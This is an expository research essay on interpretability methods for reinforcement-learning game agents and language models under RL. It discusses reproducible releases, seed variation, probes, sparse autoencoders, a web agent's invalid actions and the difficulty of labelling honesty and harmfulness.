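Retraining an agent produces a different agent, which generates different data. In the room with the coin, 20 routes of six moves lead from the starting corner to the coin, and a robot earns the same reward for following any of them. One training run might produce a robot that goes up the left wall and along the top, and another might produce one that goes along the bottom and up the right wall. The starting corner is the only square where both robots make a decision. A researcher could fit a probe for "the robot is in the top-left corner" to the first robot's rollouts but not to the second's,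 because the second robot never visits that corner.

### What a release needs to contain

| Item | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The researcher has to train a different agent |
| Exact environment version and set of levels | The agent meets different objects, layouts or difficulty |
| Observation preprocessing | The network receives inputs unlike those it trained on |
| Action-sampling rule | The agent visits different states |
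| Recorded rollouts, or the random seeds that produced them | The probe trains on different examples |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Nobody can check when a concept appeared |
| Several training seeds | A quirk of one run can pass for a result of the training method |

The choice of levels can greatly change the data a probe is fitted on. The main Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 99.3% of the levels in the standard test set but 76.6% of the medium-difficulty levels. If solved episodes last 30 moves and failed ones run to the limit of 120, failed episodes supply about 3% of the steps on the standard set and 55% on the medium one. This agent walks in circles once it has made a level unsolvable, so a probe fitted on the medium levels could learn mostly from steps where the agent has nothing left to plan.

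Preprocessing errors are easy to miss because the network still outputs an action and no error message appears. The Sokoban network, for example, receives a picture with one pixel per square and colour values divided by 255. If a researcher forgets the division, every input is 255 times too large. Some agents also rescale their observations using averages collected during training, which may be in a separate file from the weights. The agent can play badly without them.

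The action-sampling rule determines whether the agent always takes its most probable action or draws one at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If the most probable action has a probability of 95% at every step, an agent that samples will take that action at each of the first 30 steps in only 21% of episodes (0.95^30). An agent with the same weights will therefore visit states at different frequencies under the two rules.

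Random seeds can replace recorded rollouts only if the software and hardware still produce exactly the same numbers. Recordings avoid this problem, but anyone replicating the work also needs to know which steps the probe used. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode because the agent was still forming its plan. In a 30-step episode, that removes a sixth of the data, probably the part where the probe would do worst.

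Intermediate checkpoints help researchers compare algorithms at equal skill, as well as track when a concept appears. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers sometimes need this kind of comparison. If one algorithm usually beats another, their final agents differ in skill as well as in training method, but an earlier checkpoint of the stronger agent may match the weaker one's score.

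### When retraining goes wrong

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own networks from the description in a 2019 study and had difficulty replicating its results. They confirmed with the 2019 team that a typographical error had made some of the study's parameter counts wrong. The original training code summed the losses over all the steps in a batch, while theirs averaged them, so they had to divide several other settings by 640. They also had to leave out a common adjustment, which rescales the estimates of how much better each action was than expected.

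Even so, they matched the published learning curves for only two of the three network designs. The third, their smallest recurrent network, was less stable in training. Another group had earlier tried to retrain the main design, but their agent learned considerably more slowly and reached a lower peak.

If a probe fails on a retrained agent, the concept may depend on the original training run, or the new agent may not have learned to play as well. Comparing the two agents' scores on the same levels helps separate these explanations, although agents with equal scores can still behave differently.

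### Open agents

The Atari Zoo, released by Such and colleagues, is the broadest collection built for studying trained agents. It covers 55 games and seven algorithms. The researchers trained agents with five of the algorithms themselves, using at least three random seeds per game for each algorithm, or at least 825 training runs in total. They took the agents for the other two algorithms from an earlier release that contained only final networks.

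For their own runs, they saved networks after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and a billion frames, and at the end of training. They also saved the network of any agent that reached human-level scores at the point when it did so. They included each network before training too, so a researcher can compare a trained network with its untrained version without guessing how the weights were initialised.

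Each saved network comes with a 2,500-step recording of the original screens, the processed inputs, the hidden activations and the console's 1,024 bits of memory. Researchers can often work out labels such as the ball's position from the memory, so they can fit a probe without running the agent. But if each step lasts four frames, as is usual in Atari research, 2,500 steps is less than three minutes of play. That may contain too few episodes to hold out whole ones for testing, in which case many probes would need new rollouts from the weights.

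The Sokoban networks cover a single game in much more depth. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Trained learned planners*, list the best run for each of three designs, with between 0.99 and 3.07 million parameters. They also supply the trained probes and sparse autoencoders, so other researchers can test the same probe instead of fitting a new one. The repository, *learned-planner*, contains five runs of the main design, and the levels are also public.

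The 2020 CoinRun study released its main network, edited versions of it, the 14 networks from its experiment on training levels, and networks for all 16 Procgen games. Garcin and colleagues state that their code, trained models and data are accessible. These should include actors and critics trained both with a shared trunk and separately. A smaller release, *ReMDM Planner*, includes recurrent agents trained with proximal policy optimization on Craftax, a survival and crafting game. These agents mainly supplied examples for training another kind of planner.

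Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of RL algorithms, has a companion collection of well over 100 trained agents for Atari, simulated robots and simple control tasks. The collection was designed for training and benchmarking, so it usually offers one finished agent for each combination of algorithm and environment.

Game-engine projects publish far more checkpoints. Volunteers have produced thousands of networks for Leela Chess Zero and hundreds for KataGo, a Go program. But most of these networks are successive stages of a few long training runs, so they can't replace separate runs with independent seeds. Both projects also publish games that their networks played against themselves. Tree search chose the moves in those games, so a researcher who wants more data of the same kind needs the search settings as well as the weights.

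| Release | Environments | Agents or seeds | Intermediate checkpoints | Recorded data | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Zoo, Such and colleagues | 55 Atari games | At least 825 runs, three or more seeds each | Yes, for five of seven algorithms | 2,500 steps per network | Visualisation tools rely on an old version of TensorFlow |
| Stable-Baselines3 collection | Atari, control, simulated robots | Over 100, usually one per combination | Rarely | Rarely | Library changed its environment interface in 2023 |
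| CoinRun release | CoinRun and 16 Procgen games | 14 in the experiment on training levels, plus others | None described | Sample episodes in the online displays | Analysis tools rely on an old version of TensorFlow |
| Sokoban networks, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Sokoban | Five seeds of the main design | Files labelled by training step | Public levels, trained probes | Probes added about three months after the networks |
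| Garcin and colleagues | Procgen, continuous control | Shared and separate networks | Not specified | Data promised with the models | Released with the 2025 paper |
| *ReMDM Planner* | Two versions of Craftax | Planners and the agents that taught them | Latest step listed | Not specified | Training and evaluation code supplied |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | Thousands of networks, few independent runs | Yes | Self-play games | Volunteer project since 2018 |
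| KataGo | Go | Hundreds of networks, few independent runs | Yes | Self-play games | Public training run since 2020 |

Old checkpoints can be hard to load because their code may need packages that no longer install on a current computer. A researcher can convert the weights to a newer format, then check the conversion by running both versions on the same recorded observations and comparing the action probabilities. This check is much easier if the release includes recordings.

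### Suites of language models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia suite in 2023 to support research on how language models change during training. It contains 16 models, one for each combination of eight sizes and two versions of the training text. Each model has 154 checkpoints, for a total of 2,464. The training text is public, and models trained on the same version were given it in the same order. The suite later gained 45 more training runs, with nine new seeds for each of five small sizes.

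The Atari Zoo has a comparable number of saved networks. It has at most 8,250, or ten from each of 825 runs, but some runs have fewer because they never reached human-level scores. These networks are spread over 55 games, and the few from each run are far apart in training. If a concept appears between the two-hour and four-hour networks, researchers can't narrow down the time further without retraining. Pythia models, by contrast, have a checkpoint every 1,000 updates for most of their training.

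Researchers can also study open language models during RL. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data and checkpoints from pretraining and later stages, including RL. However, these models are far larger than the Sokoban networks, and repeating the whole training with several seeds would be very expensive. A set of RL prompts is also an incomplete record of the on-policy data, because the model writes the responses during training.

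### Are open agents scarce?

Anyone can download hundreds of trained agents, and small ones take little compute to train, but few releases combine several seeds, closely spaced checkpoints, recorded data and working software. The Atari Zoo has several seeds and recordings but few checkpoints per run. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo have many checkpoints and games but few independent runs. The Sokoban networks come closest to what Sharkey and colleagues wanted from a standard test subject, since they are small, open and available in several seeds.

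Such and colleagues suggest that researchers share RL agents less often than other networks partly because the agents are harder to reuse. People use image networks and word representations as starting points for new tasks, but an agent trained on one Atari game has few obvious uses beyond that game. The main reason to download an agent may be to study it, and until recently few people studied such agents.

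How severe the shortage is also depends on the research question. A single good agent is enough to test whether random play changes a probe score. Comparing when a concept appears across seeds requires many checkpoints from several runs, and most of the releases in the table are inadequate for this.

### How much do seeds vary?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents that score similarly but behave differently. McGrath and colleagues saw this in AlphaZero, whose runs learned many of the same chess concepts at similar times but came to prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez.

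In the CoinRun experiment on training levels, the two agents trained on 10,000 levels completed 97.5% and 97.4% of new levels, but the two researchers who judged their features disagreed about which agent was more interpretable. One judged 90% of the first agent's features interpretable and 54% of the second's, while the other gave 56% and 73%. They also disagreed about which agent was more interpretable at 3,000 training levels. Interpretability may well have varied between seeds, but the judgements were too inconsistent to measure by how much.

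Probe scores are less subjective, but their published error margins often leave out variation between seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues reported an F1 score of 86.4%, plus or minus 0.1 points, for their main box probe. They calculated this margin by repeatedly resampling the test data from one selected network. It shows that more data from that network would hardly change the score, but not how much the score would change with another training run. The margins on Bush and colleagues' interventions came from five probes fitted to the same agent, so they also leave out variation between training runs.

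Collecting more episodes from one agent doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between seeds. If recovery varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, one agent's score is uncertain by about 0.10 as an estimate for the training method, even with a million episodes. Averaging the scores of five agents trained with different seeds reduces the standard error to 0.10 / √5, or about 0.045.

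A similar calculation applies to findings that an agent either shows or doesn't. If a share p of all training runs would show the finding, the chance that n independent runs all show it is

pⁿ

If 55% of training runs produced the finding, five runs would all show it only 5% of the time. Five successes out of five are therefore fairly good evidence that the finding occurs in most runs. Three successes out of three are consistent with any share above about 37%, and one success in a single agent is consistent with any share above 5%. These figures assume that the researcher didn't choose which runs to report after seeing the results.

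### Findings that other researchers have repeated

The plan representation in Sokoban is the best-replicated finding, since Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each found it in networks they had trained separately. The replication wasn't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso was an author of both studies, and Taufeeque et al. adapted their probe layout and some of the concepts from Bush et al.

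They also repeated the box probe on their two other network designs. It reached an F1 score of 72.3% on the smallest recurrent network and 84.5% on a network without recurrence. These scores aren't directly comparable with the main network's 86.4%, because the tests used easier levels and the non-recurrent network's probe had 1,024 inputs per square instead of 192. Most of the evidence for these two designs shows that probes can read the plan, and much less of it addresses whether the agent uses that plan.

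Findings from more than one agent and more than one method agree more closely on how the main design builds its plans. Bush and colleagues saw the decoded plans grow from both the boxes and the targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues later found a matching mechanism in the weights of their main network and four others.

Behavioural findings are easier to repeat, because no one has to choose a layer or fit a probe. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an account of the same networks by the research organisation FAR.AI, confirms the 2019 finding that these agents play better when given extra computation before their first move. With six extra steps, the success rate rose by 4.7%. This supports the idea that the agents plan, but only the probes and interventions provide evidence about how the network stores the plan.

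Because the CoinRun network's weights were public, jbkjr and Langosco's team could test the original agent on levels with the coin moved. If they had tested a retrained agent instead and found that it ignored the coin, they still wouldn't have known whether the original did too.

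## How far the contrast with language models holds

The comparison so far has mostly been with language models in pretraining, when the text exists before the model does. Many language models now also go through RL, and some act on websites or in games, where researchers probing them face several of the same difficulties.

### Learning from their own text

In RL on a language model, the prompt is the starting state, each token the model writes is an action, and the text so far is the current state. A program scores the finished response, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of responses, so the policy again determines the training data.

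*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes an extreme case in which, during one heavily trained run, responses to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to print only the answer. A researcher who probed every token of 1,000 responses would have 205,000 examples at the start and 9,000 at the end, and the later examples would include hardly any worked steps. A probe for an arithmetic concept could fail on the later data even if the network still had the concept. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length for problems from other collections.

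The source of a probe's training text also matters when the model's weights stay the same. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Papernotes' summary of a conference paper, describes a comparison of probes trained on a model's own responses with probes trained on off-policy ones. Probes for behaviour that is plain in the text worked well in new settings, but probes for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were much more fragile.

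Language models are still easier to probe than game agents in some ways. In plain text generation, the next state is the old text plus one token, so a researcher can recreate any state by pasting in the text. A standard transformer has no other memory, so the pasted text also supplies the whole history. By contrast, the researcher who put a recurrent agent in the right room without the key had to invent a memory for it. Text that the model would never have written can still produce unusual activations, but pretraining usually includes a great variety of writing.

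The pretrained model is also a useful reference because it already represents most of the concepts a researcher might probe for before RL begins. An agent that starts from random weights can be compared only with an untrained network. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One successor had been trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model. Each pretrained model received the same tokens as its two successors.

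Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The direction separating the two kinds of request had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If nothing else changes, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the classes after a rotation of θ, so it would keep 82% at 35 degrees. In the imitating models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, partly because the direction had rotated towards directions in which the requests hardly varied.

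These results provide little evidence about RL on its own. Tsatsos left out models trained only by RL because their activations barely differed from those of the pretrained models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that RL with checkable rewards largely preserved concept directions, while training on example responses shifted and shrank several of them.

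*Beyond Fixed Directions* reports a much larger change in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. After RL, the direction separating maths problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original, a rotation of about 63 degrees. New probes still separated the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.99. The RL checkpoint also came from another developer, so its training was less well controlled. A researcher reusing an old probe after RL therefore has to test it on the new model.

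### Training without a critic

Several common RL methods for language models train no critic. One is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic's predictions with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. If response i earns a reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes the tokens of that response more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing.

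A language model trained with GRPO has no value head, which removes the confound of the shared trunk. No value error trains the network's layers, and no concept in them can be used only to predict value. In the corridor with gold and silver coins, by contrast, the metal changed the predicted reward but not the robot's moves. If erasing a concept changes the language model's output, it has changed the token probabilities, because the model has no other output.

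GRPO also avoids targets that contain the network's own predictions, but its training signal still changes as the model improves. A correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 when the model gets two of eight answers right, and 0.58 when it gets six right.

Language models can contain information about future reward without having a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small nonlinear probes to predict from a model's activations on a problem whether the model would go on to solve it. The probes did about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's activations as with all of them. The researchers found such "value neurons" in both RL-trained models and ordinary chat models.

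They offer a theoretical reason to expect this. For an ideal policy that balances reward against randomness,

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the state, and τ sets the amount of randomness. But the policy depends only on the difference between Q and V. Adding 1 to both leaves every probability the same, so the equation gives a network no need to represent V itself. The researchers present the argument as motivation and not as a proof.

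Xu and colleagues' interventions are more informative. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on maths problems. Averaged over four early layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, recall accuracy changed by only a few points. These neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but perhaps not because they encode value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some may just have unusually large activations, so that removing them would do a lot of damage whatever they encode.

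### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 12 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 12 at the next. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* avoids this by training a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its RL checkpoints, then freezing it.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The researchers trained it with GRPO on maths problems for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, including the original. A response earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required tag or box. The autoencoder had 12,288 features and learned from activations at the last token of each prompt. Since every checkpoint read the same prompts, the changes came from the network and not from its responses. For each feature f, the researchers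 measured the drift

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

where ā_f(0) is the feature's mean activation in the original model and ā_f(T) is its mean at the final checkpoint.

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markup around formulas, while those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in a problem. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The study lists drifts of up to 0.81 elsewhere, apparently on a different scale. Similar kinds of features grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but interventions on those models were inconclusive.

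To test whether these features affected performance, the researchers added the directions of the strengthened ones to the original model's activations:

| Model | Correct answer in any format | Required format | Correct and in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Original with features added | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
| After RL | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

Most of the measured gain from RL therefore came from presenting answers in the form that earned the reward. According to the paper's summary, the added features account for about 80% of the gain, but here they reproduced slightly more than all of it. Both figures are imprecise because the confidence intervals on the last column extend about 7 points either side. Doubling the strength of the edit reduced the score to zero.

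Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the model gave a correct answer in any format 40.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the original model on the same test. The researchers also found a small set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model reduced accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only 6 points of a gain of about 34, so reading and removing features was much easier than using them to reproduce the effect of RL.

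All this assumes that one dictionary stays valid throughout training. The main evidence for this is that the share of variation the autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. The study also cites the constant number of active features (32), but the autoencoder's design fixes that number. A new concept could lie in the roughly half of the variation that is unexplained at every checkpoint. The paper announces a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features, but gives no results from it.

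RL could also rotate a concept's direction. If the direction turns by 60 degrees, a detector fixed on the old one picks up about half as much of the concept, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that RL had suppressed it. The data are also mismatched, because the autoencoder learned from the last tokens of prompts, while the researchers named its features by the response tokens that activated them.

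A single dictionary works less well over a whole pretraining run. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint of a small Pythia model failed on early checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains one autoencoder per checkpoint and pairs up the features that respond most similarly to the same texts. An RL agent that starts from random weights probably needs a similar method, since its early features may have little in common with its later ones. RL on a language model starts from a network with well-developed features, so a fixed dictionary is more likely to work there.

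### A web agent on live pages

A language model that acts through tools has to deal with an environment that responds. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the possible actions on the page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have.

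The researchers trained linear probes to predict these errors and tested them on whole episodes held out from training. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80. Steering along a direction taken from a later position corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. When the researchers changed the list to a numbered format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently depended on the layout of the prompt as well as on the error.

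They had less success in explaining why the errors happened, and they name several difficulties:

- The computation was spread out. The best edit to a chosen set of components corrected 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.
- The relevant part of the input varied. Corrupting the action list changed the model's choice only if it hadn't used the same page element before. In about half of the valid steps, it had, and could copy the element from its own history.
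- Each action changed the next input, so no two steps shared a comparable starting point for activation patching. When the researchers removed the chosen action from the list to make a matching pair, the model produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged after one step.
- Existing sparse autoencoders had learned from ordinary text. The features that best separated valid from invalid actions had no clear connection with the errors.
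- No standard tests exist for judging explanations of an agent's behaviour.

The model's weights stayed fixed, so changes during training can't explain any of this. Aghzal and colleagues call the third difficulty a failure of "stationarity", meaning that inputs change from step to step within an episode. A game agent has this problem too, but a simulator can return the game to an earlier state. A live website may have changed by the next visit, and no one outside the company that runs it can edit the site's hidden state. The web agent is harder to study than the Sokoban agent in this respect.

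### The advantages of a game

A simulator can supply the exact state of the environment at every step, so researchers can get millions of correct labels with almost no effort. In small environments, a program can also compute the best action. Because these advantages come from the environment, they should apply to any network that acts in it, including a language model.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, a text drawing of a maze and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and each square was one token. The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes and marked each move as optimal or not. The share of optimal moves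 fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest.

They then used probes to reconstruct the whole maze from activations at the end of the prompt. In 11 × 11 mazes, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the model stores the map nonlinearly. But the test may have been unfair to the linear probe, because each probe received the activations together with the coordinates of one square. A linear probe can only add the contributions of the two, so it can barely describe a different layout for each maze. A separate linear probe for each square would be a better test.

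The researchers could compute the best route on any map, including the one they had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a poor choice of move. But this figure should be compared with chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even random moves would often be right on the decoded map.

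The model was hard to edit even though its labels were exact and the best play could be computed. Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching on pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. The model's choice changed only when they patched all the layers at once, and only at certain tokens. The Sokoban agent, which has thousands of times fewer parameters and a place in its memory for each square, changed its route after edits to a single layer. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but having a small network whose layout matches the board clearly helps.

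Games provide exact labels for only some concepts. In chess, the position is known exactly, but perfect play is impractical to compute, so McGrath and colleagues used another chess program's evaluations as labels. In CoinRun, no variable in the game's memory records whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. A label taken from the game's state can also differ from what the agent has inferred. If a maze agent's estimate of the goal's location is wrong, a probe that reads that estimate accurately is marked as incorrect.

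### Labels for honesty

This last problem is much worse for a concept such as honesty in text. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to know both what is true and what the model took to be true, and checking the facts establishes only what is true.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements and 200 of them are false, of which 150 are honest mistakes and 50 are lies. A probe that detects lies perfectly flags only the 50 lies. If a researcher has labelled every false statement as dishonest, this probe scores 85%, because it misses the 150 mistakes. Always answering "honest" scores 80%, so the probe has a recovery of only 0.25. A probe that detects false statements, whether or not the model is lying, would have a recovery of 1.

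Harmfulness labels have a similar problem because they record someone's judgement. The main test set in Tsatsos's study contains 450 prompts, labelled for whether a well-adjusted model should refuse them. Harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, use the same alarming words as the harmful ones. On this set, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set, the lead was as small as 0.03 in one model family, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Collecting more prompts would make these figures more precise but wouldn't settle which prompts should count as harmful.

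Many concepts in text have exact labels, such as the length of a response, the rhyme at the end of a line or the answer to a sum. A probe for one of these can be checked against its labels in much the same way as a probe for the position of a box.

### Kind, degree and effort

An RL agent's weights affect the data it collects, whereas a language model's weights in pretraining cannot alter text that already exists. This difference in kind largely disappears once the language model trains on its own responses. Plain text generation still has no environment with hidden variables or chance events of its own, but this difference also disappears when the model uses a browser.

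The availability of ground truth also differs in kind, but between concepts rather than between types of network. A game's state can be labeled exactly for any network that plays the game, including a language model, but no simulator provides exact labels for honesty.

Most of the other differences are of degree. Probe labels can depend on future actions in both kinds of model, as when a probe predicts which rhyme a language model will write or how a game agent will move a box. Representations usually change more when training starts from random weights than from a pretrained model, but developers can pretrain a game agent on recorded games, and some language models may change substantially under RL. Sharing a trunk between the actor and critic is a design choice, since game agents can have a separate network for each and a language model could have a value head.

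Suitable checkpoints and tested methods are scarce mainly because researchers have concentrated on language models, which attract this work because so many people use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey whose main text runs to more than 120 pages, explains its core methods largely through transformers and gives about one page to whether they transfer to other architectures. But this work has not yet produced all the tools needed to study language models as agents. The web agent's difficulties included missing benchmarks and autoencoders trained on the wrong kind of data. For small game agents, the missing material would be fairly easy to make, since a researcher can train several seeds, save closely spaced checkpoints and label every state automatically.
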